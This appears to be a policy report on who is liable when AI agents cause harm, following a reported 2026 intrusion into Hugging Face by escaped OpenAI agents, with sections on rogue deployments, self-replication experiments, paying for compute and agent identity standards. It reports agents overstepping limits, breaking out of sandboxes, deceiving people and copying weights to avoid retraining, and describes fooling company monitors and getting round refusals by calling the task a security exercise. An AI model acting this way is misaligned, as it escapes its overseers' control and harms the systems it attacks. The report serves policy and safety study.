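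The bill still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and it doesn't apply to criminal charges. An operator can't argue "the agent did it, so I'm not responsible", but can still argue "nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this". The two arguments will often rest on the same facts, and judges will have to decide how to tell them apart. The foreseeability argument should also get weaker with time. Mishcon de Reya notes that after the publicity about Hugging Face, the next company will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen such an incident.

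Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework, Operational Agency, for finding fault by examining the agent itself. The goals people built into the agent are evidence of what those people intended. Its predictions, such as logged warnings, show what the developer could have foreseen, and its safety features show how much care the developer took. Mukherjee and Chang then graph who influenced what, so that a court can divide the blame among the developer, the operator and the user.

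In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts a group of subagents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the subagents can't be defendants, so nobody may be liable under existing doctrines. If the agent's logs show that it predicted scraping copyrighted sites would be the fastest route to its goal, Mukherjee and Chang would hold that against a developer who failed to prevent the copying.

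This framework seems helpful for showing negligence. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly and recognised that Hugging Face was outside their tasks. Under the framework, OpenAI could not easily call the attack unforeseeable just because nobody had read those discussions. Developers might respond by keeping fewer logs, unless the law required them to keep these records. The framework is less helpful for showing intent, because it treats an agent's goals as the encoded will of its makers, and the agents in the Hugging Face case pursued something their makers had forbidden. Mukherjee and Chang themselves suggest that a broad goal with foreseeable bad effects points to recklessness or negligence more than to intent.

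Another approach is to make operators pay even when they were careful. Under vicarious liability, employers already answer for what their staff do at work, even if they didn't know about it. HSF Kramer says nobody has tested whether this extends to agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks it doesn't, because a model is neither a person nor an employee. He gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer is too rough with people at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the bouncer at the door, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would have the law attribute an agent's acts to the humans behind it without calling the agent a person, but courts or legislators would have to change the existing rules.

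Weil prefers strict liability, which applies to activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, and he would extend it to developing the most advanced AI. He would also make developers buy insurance as soon as they start using a model internally, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face can happen before any product goes on sale. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which few judges are in a position to do. But developers must pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, so some developers would probably do less testing, including tests that make models safer.

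Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a criminal offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The crime would then be the release, which a person chose, so prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that anyone intended to access a particular computer. The threat of prison may also deter managers more than damages deter companies, which can treat damages as a business cost. The offence would be difficult to draft because any capable coding agent could cause cyber harm, so a broad definition would cover nearly every company that uses one.

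### What would make an operator careful

How well liability works depends on whether the victim can find the operator and whether the operator can pay. An example with invented figures shows how much both conditions matter.

A hypothetical operator's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to somebody else. For $200,000 a year, the operator could isolate the agents and pay people to watch them, which would reduce the chance to 2%. These precautions would prevent an average of 0.03 × $10 million, or $300,000, of harm a year. That is more than they cost, so they are worth buying from society's point of view, and an operator who skipped them would be negligent under a well-known test from a 1947 case.

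If the operator is strictly liable and certain to be traced, the precautions save it $300,000 in expected damages, so it buys them. If investigators trace the harm only half the time, the saving falls to $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 the precautions cost, so the operator doesn't buy them. The chance of being traced must be at least two-thirds for the precautions to be worth their cost to the operator.

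Now suppose the operator is certain to be traced but has only $2 million. It can't lose more than that, so precautions save it 0.03 × $2 million, or $60,000. It would need about $6.7 million in assets for the threat of damages to make the precautions worth their cost.

A negligence rule can give an operator a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because a careful operator owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Taking precautions therefore removes all of the operator's expected liability.

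| Operator | Saved by precautions under strict liability | Saved under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Always traced, can pay in full | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Traced half the time, can pay in full | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Always traced, has only $2 million | $60,000 | $100,000 |

Under a negligence rule, the operator in the second row would buy the $200,000 precautions after all, provided the court knows which precautions were available and judges them correctly. If the court can't tell a careful operator from a careless one, the rule loses this advantage.

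Neither rule is enough for the poor operator in the third row. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the operator couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance might, because the operator would have to pay the premium before any harm occurred. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would want its customer to take precautions and could charge much more if the operator didn't. But insurance doesn't make agents easier to trace. If investigators trace only half of all harms, the insurer pays only half the time, and precautions are worth half as much to it.

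### What authorities did in 2026

Most of the lawsuits that followed the Hugging Face intrusion came from parties other than the victim. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but its chief executive said after OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. On September 29 a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

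California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. It also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

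Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, which wouldn't deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, each would owe $44 million. An injunction might matter more than either sum because it could dictate how OpenAI runs its tests, and anyone who knowingly ignored it would be in contempt of court.

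The complaint also mentions Australian government websites. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't find out until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Any new Australian rules will come too late to have influenced the people who deployed that agent, though they may influence others.

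Duties to report incidents have needed the least adjustment. Under European data protection law, an organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a personal data breach, whether or not a human was behind it, according to HSF Kramer. Spain's data protection agency received its first notification of a breach involving an AI agent in 2026. This duty falls mainly on the organisation that suffered the breach, but the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce that rule since August 2, 2026. Prompt reports from developers would raise the chance of tracing harm to an operator, and in the example above that chance determines whether precautions are worth the money.

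### Training agents to obey the law

If penalties can't influence an agent, its developer might still train it to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. Earlier proposals would have required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read and reason about laws as written. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose placing legal duties directly on agents, which would avoid having to find a human who had the necessary intent.

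The proposal has much in its favour. The law already covers many situations that a developer wouldn't think to write a rule for, and in a democracy it has more legitimacy than one company's list of forbidden actions. If the training works, the agent would refuse a criminal's instructions and wouldn't break into another company's systems to do well on a test. It might even keep obeying the law with no operator.

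Training of this kind is about the law, but it is a behaviour-based safeguard because it works without anyone identifying a responsible party or imposing a penalty. For the same reason, it can't replace accountability when the training fails. Criminals can also retrain an open-weight model to ignore the law.

The law is often unclear, and even federal judges disagreed about whether Perplexity was probably breaking it. An agent that avoided everything arguably unlawful would refuse a lot of legitimate work, while one that took the most convenient reading of the law would provide little protection. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust.

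The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on whether knowing the rules is enough. In both the Hugging Face intrusion and AISI's tests, models went ahead with attacks they could recognise as harmful or outside their tasks. The models had received some training against such behaviour, but it failed under pressure to complete a difficult task. Developers may get better at this training, and liability would give them a reason to try. A court deciding whether an operator had been careful could ask how reliably the operator's agents obeyed the law in tests, and whether the operator had looked at the results before giving the agents internet access.

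## Agents running with no operator after copying themselves out

If developers could train agents to obey the law, the training might still work after an agent had left its developer's control. Most other safeguards depend on a provider hosting the model. A model that has copied its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine can run without a provider, so no provider logs its calls, and it has no model account to ban and no customer behind it.

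As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an agent that had copied itself out and was running independently in the world. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but still classes full escape as hypothetical. The evidence on escape therefore comes from experiments and inspections of AI companies.

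### Breaking out and copying out

OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, before they broke into Hugging Face. The model that generated their decisions was probably still running on OpenAI's servers. In *but have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor explains that developers almost certainly use separate computers to run the model and to carry out an agent's commands. An agent that takes over the second computer may reach the internet without gaining access to the model's weights.

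Developers also limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 100 days, even if nobody noticed.

As long as the model weights remain on the developer's servers, the developer can stop an escaped agent by refusing its requests to the model. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got out of a training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*. But a developer has to notice the escape first, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew.

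An agent could also move only its software, which is far smaller than the weights, and keep calling the hosted model with a stolen key. It would then run outside its developer's network but still depend on a provider.

| Situation | Where the model runs | Who can see its calls | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks out of its sandbox | The developer's servers | The developer | Ending the run |
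| The agent's software moves out and uses a stolen key | The provider's servers | The provider, under the victim's account | Revoking the key, until the agent gets another |
| Copied weights run on a rented server | A cloud company's servers | Usually nobody, though the cloud company has rental records | Closing the rental account |
| Copied weights run on hijacked machines | Strangers' machines | Nobody, unless an owner investigates | Finding and cleaning every machine |

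The person who started the LessWrong discussion wanted OpenAI to show that no copy of its model had got out during the Hugging Face incident. Another participant replied that nobody had disclosed a breach of the weights and that there was no particular reason to suspect one. A breach seems unlikely, given how developers separate their computers. The request was still reasonable, because a company that missed its agents' activity for days could also miss a copy of its model getting out.

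### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Such an agent has to get hold of new computers and start copies of itself on them, and the copies have to do the same without human help.

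In a hypothetical case from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an agent working inside an AI company learns that an upcoming evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. It obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, then copies its weights to an outside cloud service with stolen credentials. It later pays for more computers in cryptocurrency, using money it earned by reporting software flaws.

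Air and colleagues trace how developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but a 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release. These changes came while models were getting much better at replication, though a policy can reasonably put other dangers first.

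METR returned to the subject in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked inside AI companies. METR defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents need not copy themselves out of an AI company, since it already has the weights and many computers. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies monitored those models.

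METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He found that employees' agents could start cloud jobs that the monitoring system might miss, with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. He could also fool the monitors fairly easily. He still expected them to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most, because it would need to take many suspicious actions to achieve anything.

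The models were poor at planning this kind of deception. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Stealing the weights would have been even harder. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them, while Google DeepMind was still planning such a rule and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of.

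The agents' motive was probably mundane. An agent could start a rogue deployment just to get the computing power to finish a task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a password for an account with another AI model, but the account had run out of credit, so Claude searched online for a free model and used that, against its instructions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, but that METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

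METR's arrangement with the companies was too weak to hold them to account. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR seldom contested redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered poorly supported and not very relevant. This could have made the companies look somewhat better than they were.

The findings also describe the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that July only partly fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started them itself. But hundreds of them were doing work that no one had authorised and staff didn't know about.

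### Palisade's replication experiments

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested whether a model could spread once it was outside. They gave an agent one computer and told it to break into a second, copy a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each target, and they told the agent where to find the target but not what the weakness was.

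The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model running the agent | Successes in runs where it didn't refuse | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
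| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. Refusals made a large difference for some models, but Air and colleagues could often avoid them by describing the task as a security exercise.

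The copies could make further copies. In one run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers stopped it there. In repeated trials, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed the second step in only 9% of runs and the third in 6%, again excluding refusals.

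A low success rate might still be enough for the model to spread. At 9%, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce another, which takes 11 hours if each attempt takes an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. By then, the first copy could have made about 20 more, and those would have been making their own. The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that every copy has a steady supply of suitable targets.

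To host a copy, a computer needs powerful graphics chips (GPUs) and room for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. Few computers on the open internet have both. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding one that an agent can also break into, but they didn't test this. Their targets had no active defences, and each kept a login for the whole machine in a place the agent could reach, which is rare on real websites.

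Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly." In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is a good objection for most companies, but it is weaker for those that work with AI, where large model transfers are routine.

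The experiments also measured only whether models could replicate when told to. The evidence on whether they would choose to is mixed. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But in a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an apparent opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

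The runs with Claude and GPT raise a problem that guarding those models' weights doesn't solve. A hosted agent could install a downloadable model on an outside machine, give it instructions and leave it running, without any closed weights leaving the developer's servers. Shutting down the original agent wouldn't stop the new one. The new agent would probably be less capable, but it would have no provider and no operator.

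### Spreading to cheaper machines

The shortage of suitable targets would matter less if a model could run on household devices. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that 15 cheap Android TV boxes could together run a fairly large model, though slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the break-in it suffered, completed the whole replication process in a simplified test network.

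Smaller models could do many of the steps needed to replicate but couldn't reliably complete the process. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic projected a model small enough for smart-home devices could replicate by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. Parts of the process could take days on weak hardware, but the network of infected devices could still grow if each device infected enough others.

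Michael Bailey, who studies networks of hijacked devices at Georgia Tech, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he expects self-replicating models to arrive. He was less impressed by the demonstration, which used a simulated network and a trivial break-in. Criminals built large networks from cameras and routers a decade ago, and he thinks AI will mainly take over the work people had to do for each new type of device.

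Bailey's comparison makes sense for the damage such a network could do, but the lack of an operator changes who can be held responsible. Police can arrest the people who run an ordinary network of hijacked devices. If an agent started the network and no person controls it, police can only clean or disconnect the devices. The owners of hijacked TV boxes are victims, and threatening to punish thousands of them would do little to stop the agent.

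### Paying for a computer

An agent that doesn't hijack computers has to pay for them, and the companies that sell computing power and process payments can check their customers' identities. These checks would replace some of the controls that the model provider can no longer apply.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) analyses what an agent would need to support itself. Its expected income has to cover what it spends on the model, computers, storage and transaction fees, and it can afford a copy only once it has saved more than the copy costs to set up. It would depend on services that accept digital payments, including cryptocurrency.

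The running costs can be low. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. An agent may struggle to earn even that. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in any of four runs. But an agent that stole $5,000 could pay to run a small model for about three and a half to seven months at those prices while it looked for a way to earn more.

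AI safety researchers disagree about whether sellers could cut off an agent's supply of computing power. Some think it would be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computers. The most capable models need large, expensive machines, perhaps several working together. Comparatively few companies rent these out, and they could require customers to identify themselves.

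Others point out that the rule would have to cover everyone who rents or buys a machine with eight high-end GPUs, which start-ups and universities commonly buy. Every reseller in every country would have to apply it, because the agent needs to find only one reseller that doesn't.

Much of this disagreement depends on model size. Identity checks could be a serious obstacle for an escaped frontier model, which needs scarce, conspicuous equipment. They would be far less useful against a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a high-end consumer graphics card that shops sell without checking the buyer's identity. As small models improve, the checks will cover a shrinking share of the agents that could do harm.

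In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but a year later it had still not issued a final rule. The proposal targeted foreign hackers and foreign developers of large models. An agent using a stolen American identity might have passed as a domestic customer, although the document check would have been an obstacle for the models that failed AISI's simpler version of such a check in 2025.

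Attackers can also get computing power without going through a seller. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI model, and criminals sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the agent was to run on other people's models for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. This agent had human operators, but one without an operator could get its computing power the same way.

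### Hosts, accomplices and shell companies

A cloud company that unknowingly rents a server to an escaped agent has probably done nothing wrong. If it leaves the server running after a credible warning, a court might well find it negligent. Such liability would give hosts a reason to act on warnings quickly. It would work best on large companies with assets and reputations to protect, and worst on small hosts that sell anonymity and can close at short notice.

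The person who first started the agent may also be liable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" both for agents that somebody deliberately releases and for those that escape. Someone who deliberately released an agent made that choice even if they have since given up all control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers one arrangement in which each copy keeps all its income and another in which the original developer still profits. The second would be easier for police to investigate, because the payments could lead them to the developer.

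An agent without an operator may also need human help, for example to show a passport to a bank, sign a lease or plug in a machine. If someone willingly helps it, there is again a person involved who understands the law and has something to lose. Investigators can question the accomplice and search his messages, which may lead them to the machines the agent runs on.

The threat of punishment then raises the fee the agent has to pay an accomplice. If an accomplice has a 5% chance of being caught and would consider the sentence as bad as losing $500,000, he would want at least $25,000 to take the risk. At $1–2 an hour, that would pay for the smaller model's computer for 17 months to almost three years, so his fee could easily be the agent's largest expense.

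The threat of punishment deters only those human helpers who know what they are involved in. An agent could pose as a foreign employer and hire somebody to open accounts, much as criminals recruit people to pass on stolen money. That person wouldn't demand extra pay for the risk, because he wouldn't know he was taking one. The police could still find him and perhaps follow the payments, but a court might reasonably let him off.

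A shell company, which does no real business, would let an AI agent rent servers and hold money under the company's name. Somebody usually has to register the company and act as its director. If that person is directing the agent, they are its operator, and the case is ordinary misuse. If they only lend their name, their liability depends largely on what they knew, but a bank can freeze the company's money without determining whether they are liable. Registration is a weaker control when the person named is a professional who lends their name to hundreds of companies, because knowing that name does little to identify who is in charge.

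Punishment would be least effective if the accomplice were a government. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an escaped agent might offer itself to a foreign state. The state could provide computers and legal protection, and courts elsewhere would have little power over the officials involved. An agent without such a protector would still have to deal with ordinary businesses, which could refuse to serve any agent that couldn't show who was responsible for it.

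## Identity schemes that tie an agent to a responsible person

A business that wants to know who is responsible for an agent needs evidence it can check, often about an agent it has never dealt with. It usually gets none today, because many agents log in as their users and the business can't tell the two apart. Engineers call this *impersonation*. The alternative is *delegation*, in which the agent has its own identity and shows recorded permission from the user. An *agent identity scheme* is a technical standard that lets an agent prove what it is, whom it acts for and what it may do.

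*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. A shop, bank or other third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

Three tokens provide the evidence. The first, the user's ID token, is already in use. When someone logs in to a website with a Google account, Google acts as an *identity provider* and signs a token that identifies the person to the website. The second, an agent-ID token, identifies the agent and can include details such as its abilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, records the user's permission for the agent to act. The user signs it, and it contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach the permission to a different user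 or agent. It also lists the permitted actions and gives an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled the permission.

The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, two protocols that many websites already use. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, so a calendar can, for example, read bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds the ID token.

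### A $200 grant from start to finish

Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy camping equipment from an online shop that has her card on file. She logs in to her identity provider, registers the agent and signs a permission for purchases of up to $200 at that shop until 6 p.m. The agent never receives her password or card number.

At noon the agent starts a subagent to find a sleeping bag for no more than $50. The agent sends its own token to the identity provider and requests a narrower one for the subagent, a procedure called token exchange. The provider confirms that $50 is within the $200 limit and issues a token that expires at 5 p.m. If the agent had shared its own token, the subagent could have spent the full $200, and the shop couldn't have told which agent had spent it. The new token has separate fields for the user and for the agent acting on her behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic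 AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends this separation.

At 1 p.m. the subagent orders a sleeping bag for $45, and the shop checks the token.

| Check | What the shop finds | What would make it refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The identity provider signed this exact token | Somebody changed $50 to $500 after the provider signed it |
| User | Ana | The shop has banned Ana |
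| Actor | The subagent, started by Ana's agent | A different agent is using the token |
| Scope | A $45 purchase under a $50 limit | The order costs $60 |
| Expiry | The token is valid until 5 p.m. | The order arrives at 5:01 p.m. |

The order passes, and the shop records that the subagent bought the sleeping bag for Ana. If the subagent had used Ana's own login, the records would show only Ana.

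These checks don't protect the overall budget. If an agent with a $200 budget starts five subagents with $50 each, every limit is below $200, but together they could spend $250. Somebody has to keep a running total, and even then two subagents that order in the same second might both find that the money is still available. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system their company sells, which solves this by reserving the money before approving a purchase. Once four subagents have reserved $50 each, the fifth gets nothing. One shop can do this alone, but if the subagents buy from several shops, only a bank or identity provider can see the total.

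### Why limits can only shrink, and what revocation does

An agent may pass on less authority than it has, but never more. If Ana's agent could give a subagent a $500 limit, it could use the subagent to get around her $200 limit. The rule also limits the damage if hidden instructions on a web page hijack one of the agents, because the attacker can misuse only the authority that agent already has.

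In token exchange, the identity provider enforces this rule, so an agent has to contact it for each new subagent. Token formats such as macaroons let agents narrow their tokens without contacting anybody. They use a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can work out the key. The issuer has a secret key K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

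s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $200")

It gives s₁ to Ana's agent, which computes the next code itself:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $50")

The subagent gets s₂ and the list of restrictions. It can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the $50 limit, because that would require s₁. When the subagent places an order, the issuer recomputes the codes from K and applies every restriction on the list.

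At 3 p.m. Ana revokes the grant. The subagent's authority came entirely from her permission, so its token should stop working too. If the shop contacts the identity provider before each sale, the subagent's next order fails. If the shop checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token still passes and the subagent can keep buying until 5 p.m. Five-minute tokens would reduce this delay from two hours to at most five minutes, but the agents would have to keep renewing them.

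South calls revocation "largely unsolved". It is hardest when agents have narrowed their tokens offline, since the issuer may not know which tokens exist. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework notifies services of revocations almost immediately, but it helps only with services that use it. South also suggests limiting how often an agent can use a token. If the subagent's token covers a single purchase, a late revocation costs Ana at most $50.

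Revocation can also go too far when several people share a subagent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA that records who authorised whom in a graph. If one person withdraws permission, the subagent keeps its access as long as someone else has independently authorised it.

Revocation takes away the subagent's authority but doesn't shut it down. The subagent can keep reading websites or using other accounts until the operator's software stops it. Ana also still has to return the sleeping bag.

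### Who vouches for the identity

Every signature in the example depends on somebody having vouched for Ana at the start. The main proposals differ in who that is.

| Family | Who issues the root identity | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | An identity provider, such as Google or an employer | The provider, though perhaps only for the fact that the user controls an account |
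| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | The owner creates the identifier, and a bank, government or other issuer signs statements about its owner | The issuer, for the statements it signed |
| Signed payment mandates | Whoever vouches for the user's signing key, such as a bank | The user, for particular purchases |
| Agent instance identifiers | The company that runs or supplies the agent | That company, if the identifier leads to it |
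| Signed web requests | The agent service, which publishes a key on its own web domain | Whoever controls the domain |

With OAuth and OpenID Connect, tying an agent to a responsible person depends largely on how well the provider has identified the user. An employer knows its staff, but a free email service may have confirmed only that the user has the password. The agent itself can be even harder to trace. South criticises an early feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that let any program register itself automatically. This produced large numbers of registered programs with no link to a developer or company, so even a valid token might not identify anyone responsible.

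A decentralised identifier is based on a cryptographic key that its owner can create without anyone's approval. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about that owner, for example that a bank has checked her passport. She can show it to a shop without involving the bank, and can often reveal one fact while hiding the rest. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, think this approach suits agents because people copy and retire them too quickly for a central registrar to keep up. But they assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. In the earlier calculation, such an identifier adds almost nothing to c, the cost of replacing a banned account, unless a service also demands a credential that is hard to get.

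Payment mandates are narrower because they cover only purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two signed records. An Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, such as "buy a sleeping bag for under $50", and a Cart Mandate records approval of the exact purchase. The user can let the agent produce the Cart Mandate if the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. If the user later denies having ordered anything, the shop has their signed instruction.

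Some payment systems don't identify anyone. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a website answers a request with a price and the agent pays without having an account there. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent commerce, describes this as a way to buy data and computing power without an existing billing relationship. The payment shows that the agent has money, but not who is responsible for the agent.

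Alan Chan and others have proposed giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, and South and colleagues build on that work in their agent-ID token. An instance identifier would distinguish Ana's subagent from thousands of identical copies working for other people, which would help an operator find and stop one faulty copy. It is much less useful for banning a hostile operator, who can start another copy with a new identifier.

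### Standards and adoption

Standards bodies were still working on most of this in late 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. On October 27 it published ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, along with minimal and revocable access and a record of actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practical guide, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity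 and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

Engineers have submitted competing drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts aren't standards, and they expire after six months. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new ones. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and what agents need. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said that the people who responded to NIST were also divided, with more of them favouring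 gradual change.

Web Bot Auth is the best-developed scheme for ordinary websites. An agent service signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its web domain. The website can then tell which service sent the request (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*), but not which user was behind it.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers web traffic, illustrates this problem with the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client has her try to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which runs a system for proving that somebody is a unique human, proposed a remedy called Trusted Agent Delegation. It includes a *hashed user ID*, a code that stands for one customer of an agent service without naming them. A site could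 block that code and keep serving everyone else. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the companies are forming a coalition to take agent identity to the IETF, but its members haven't been named.

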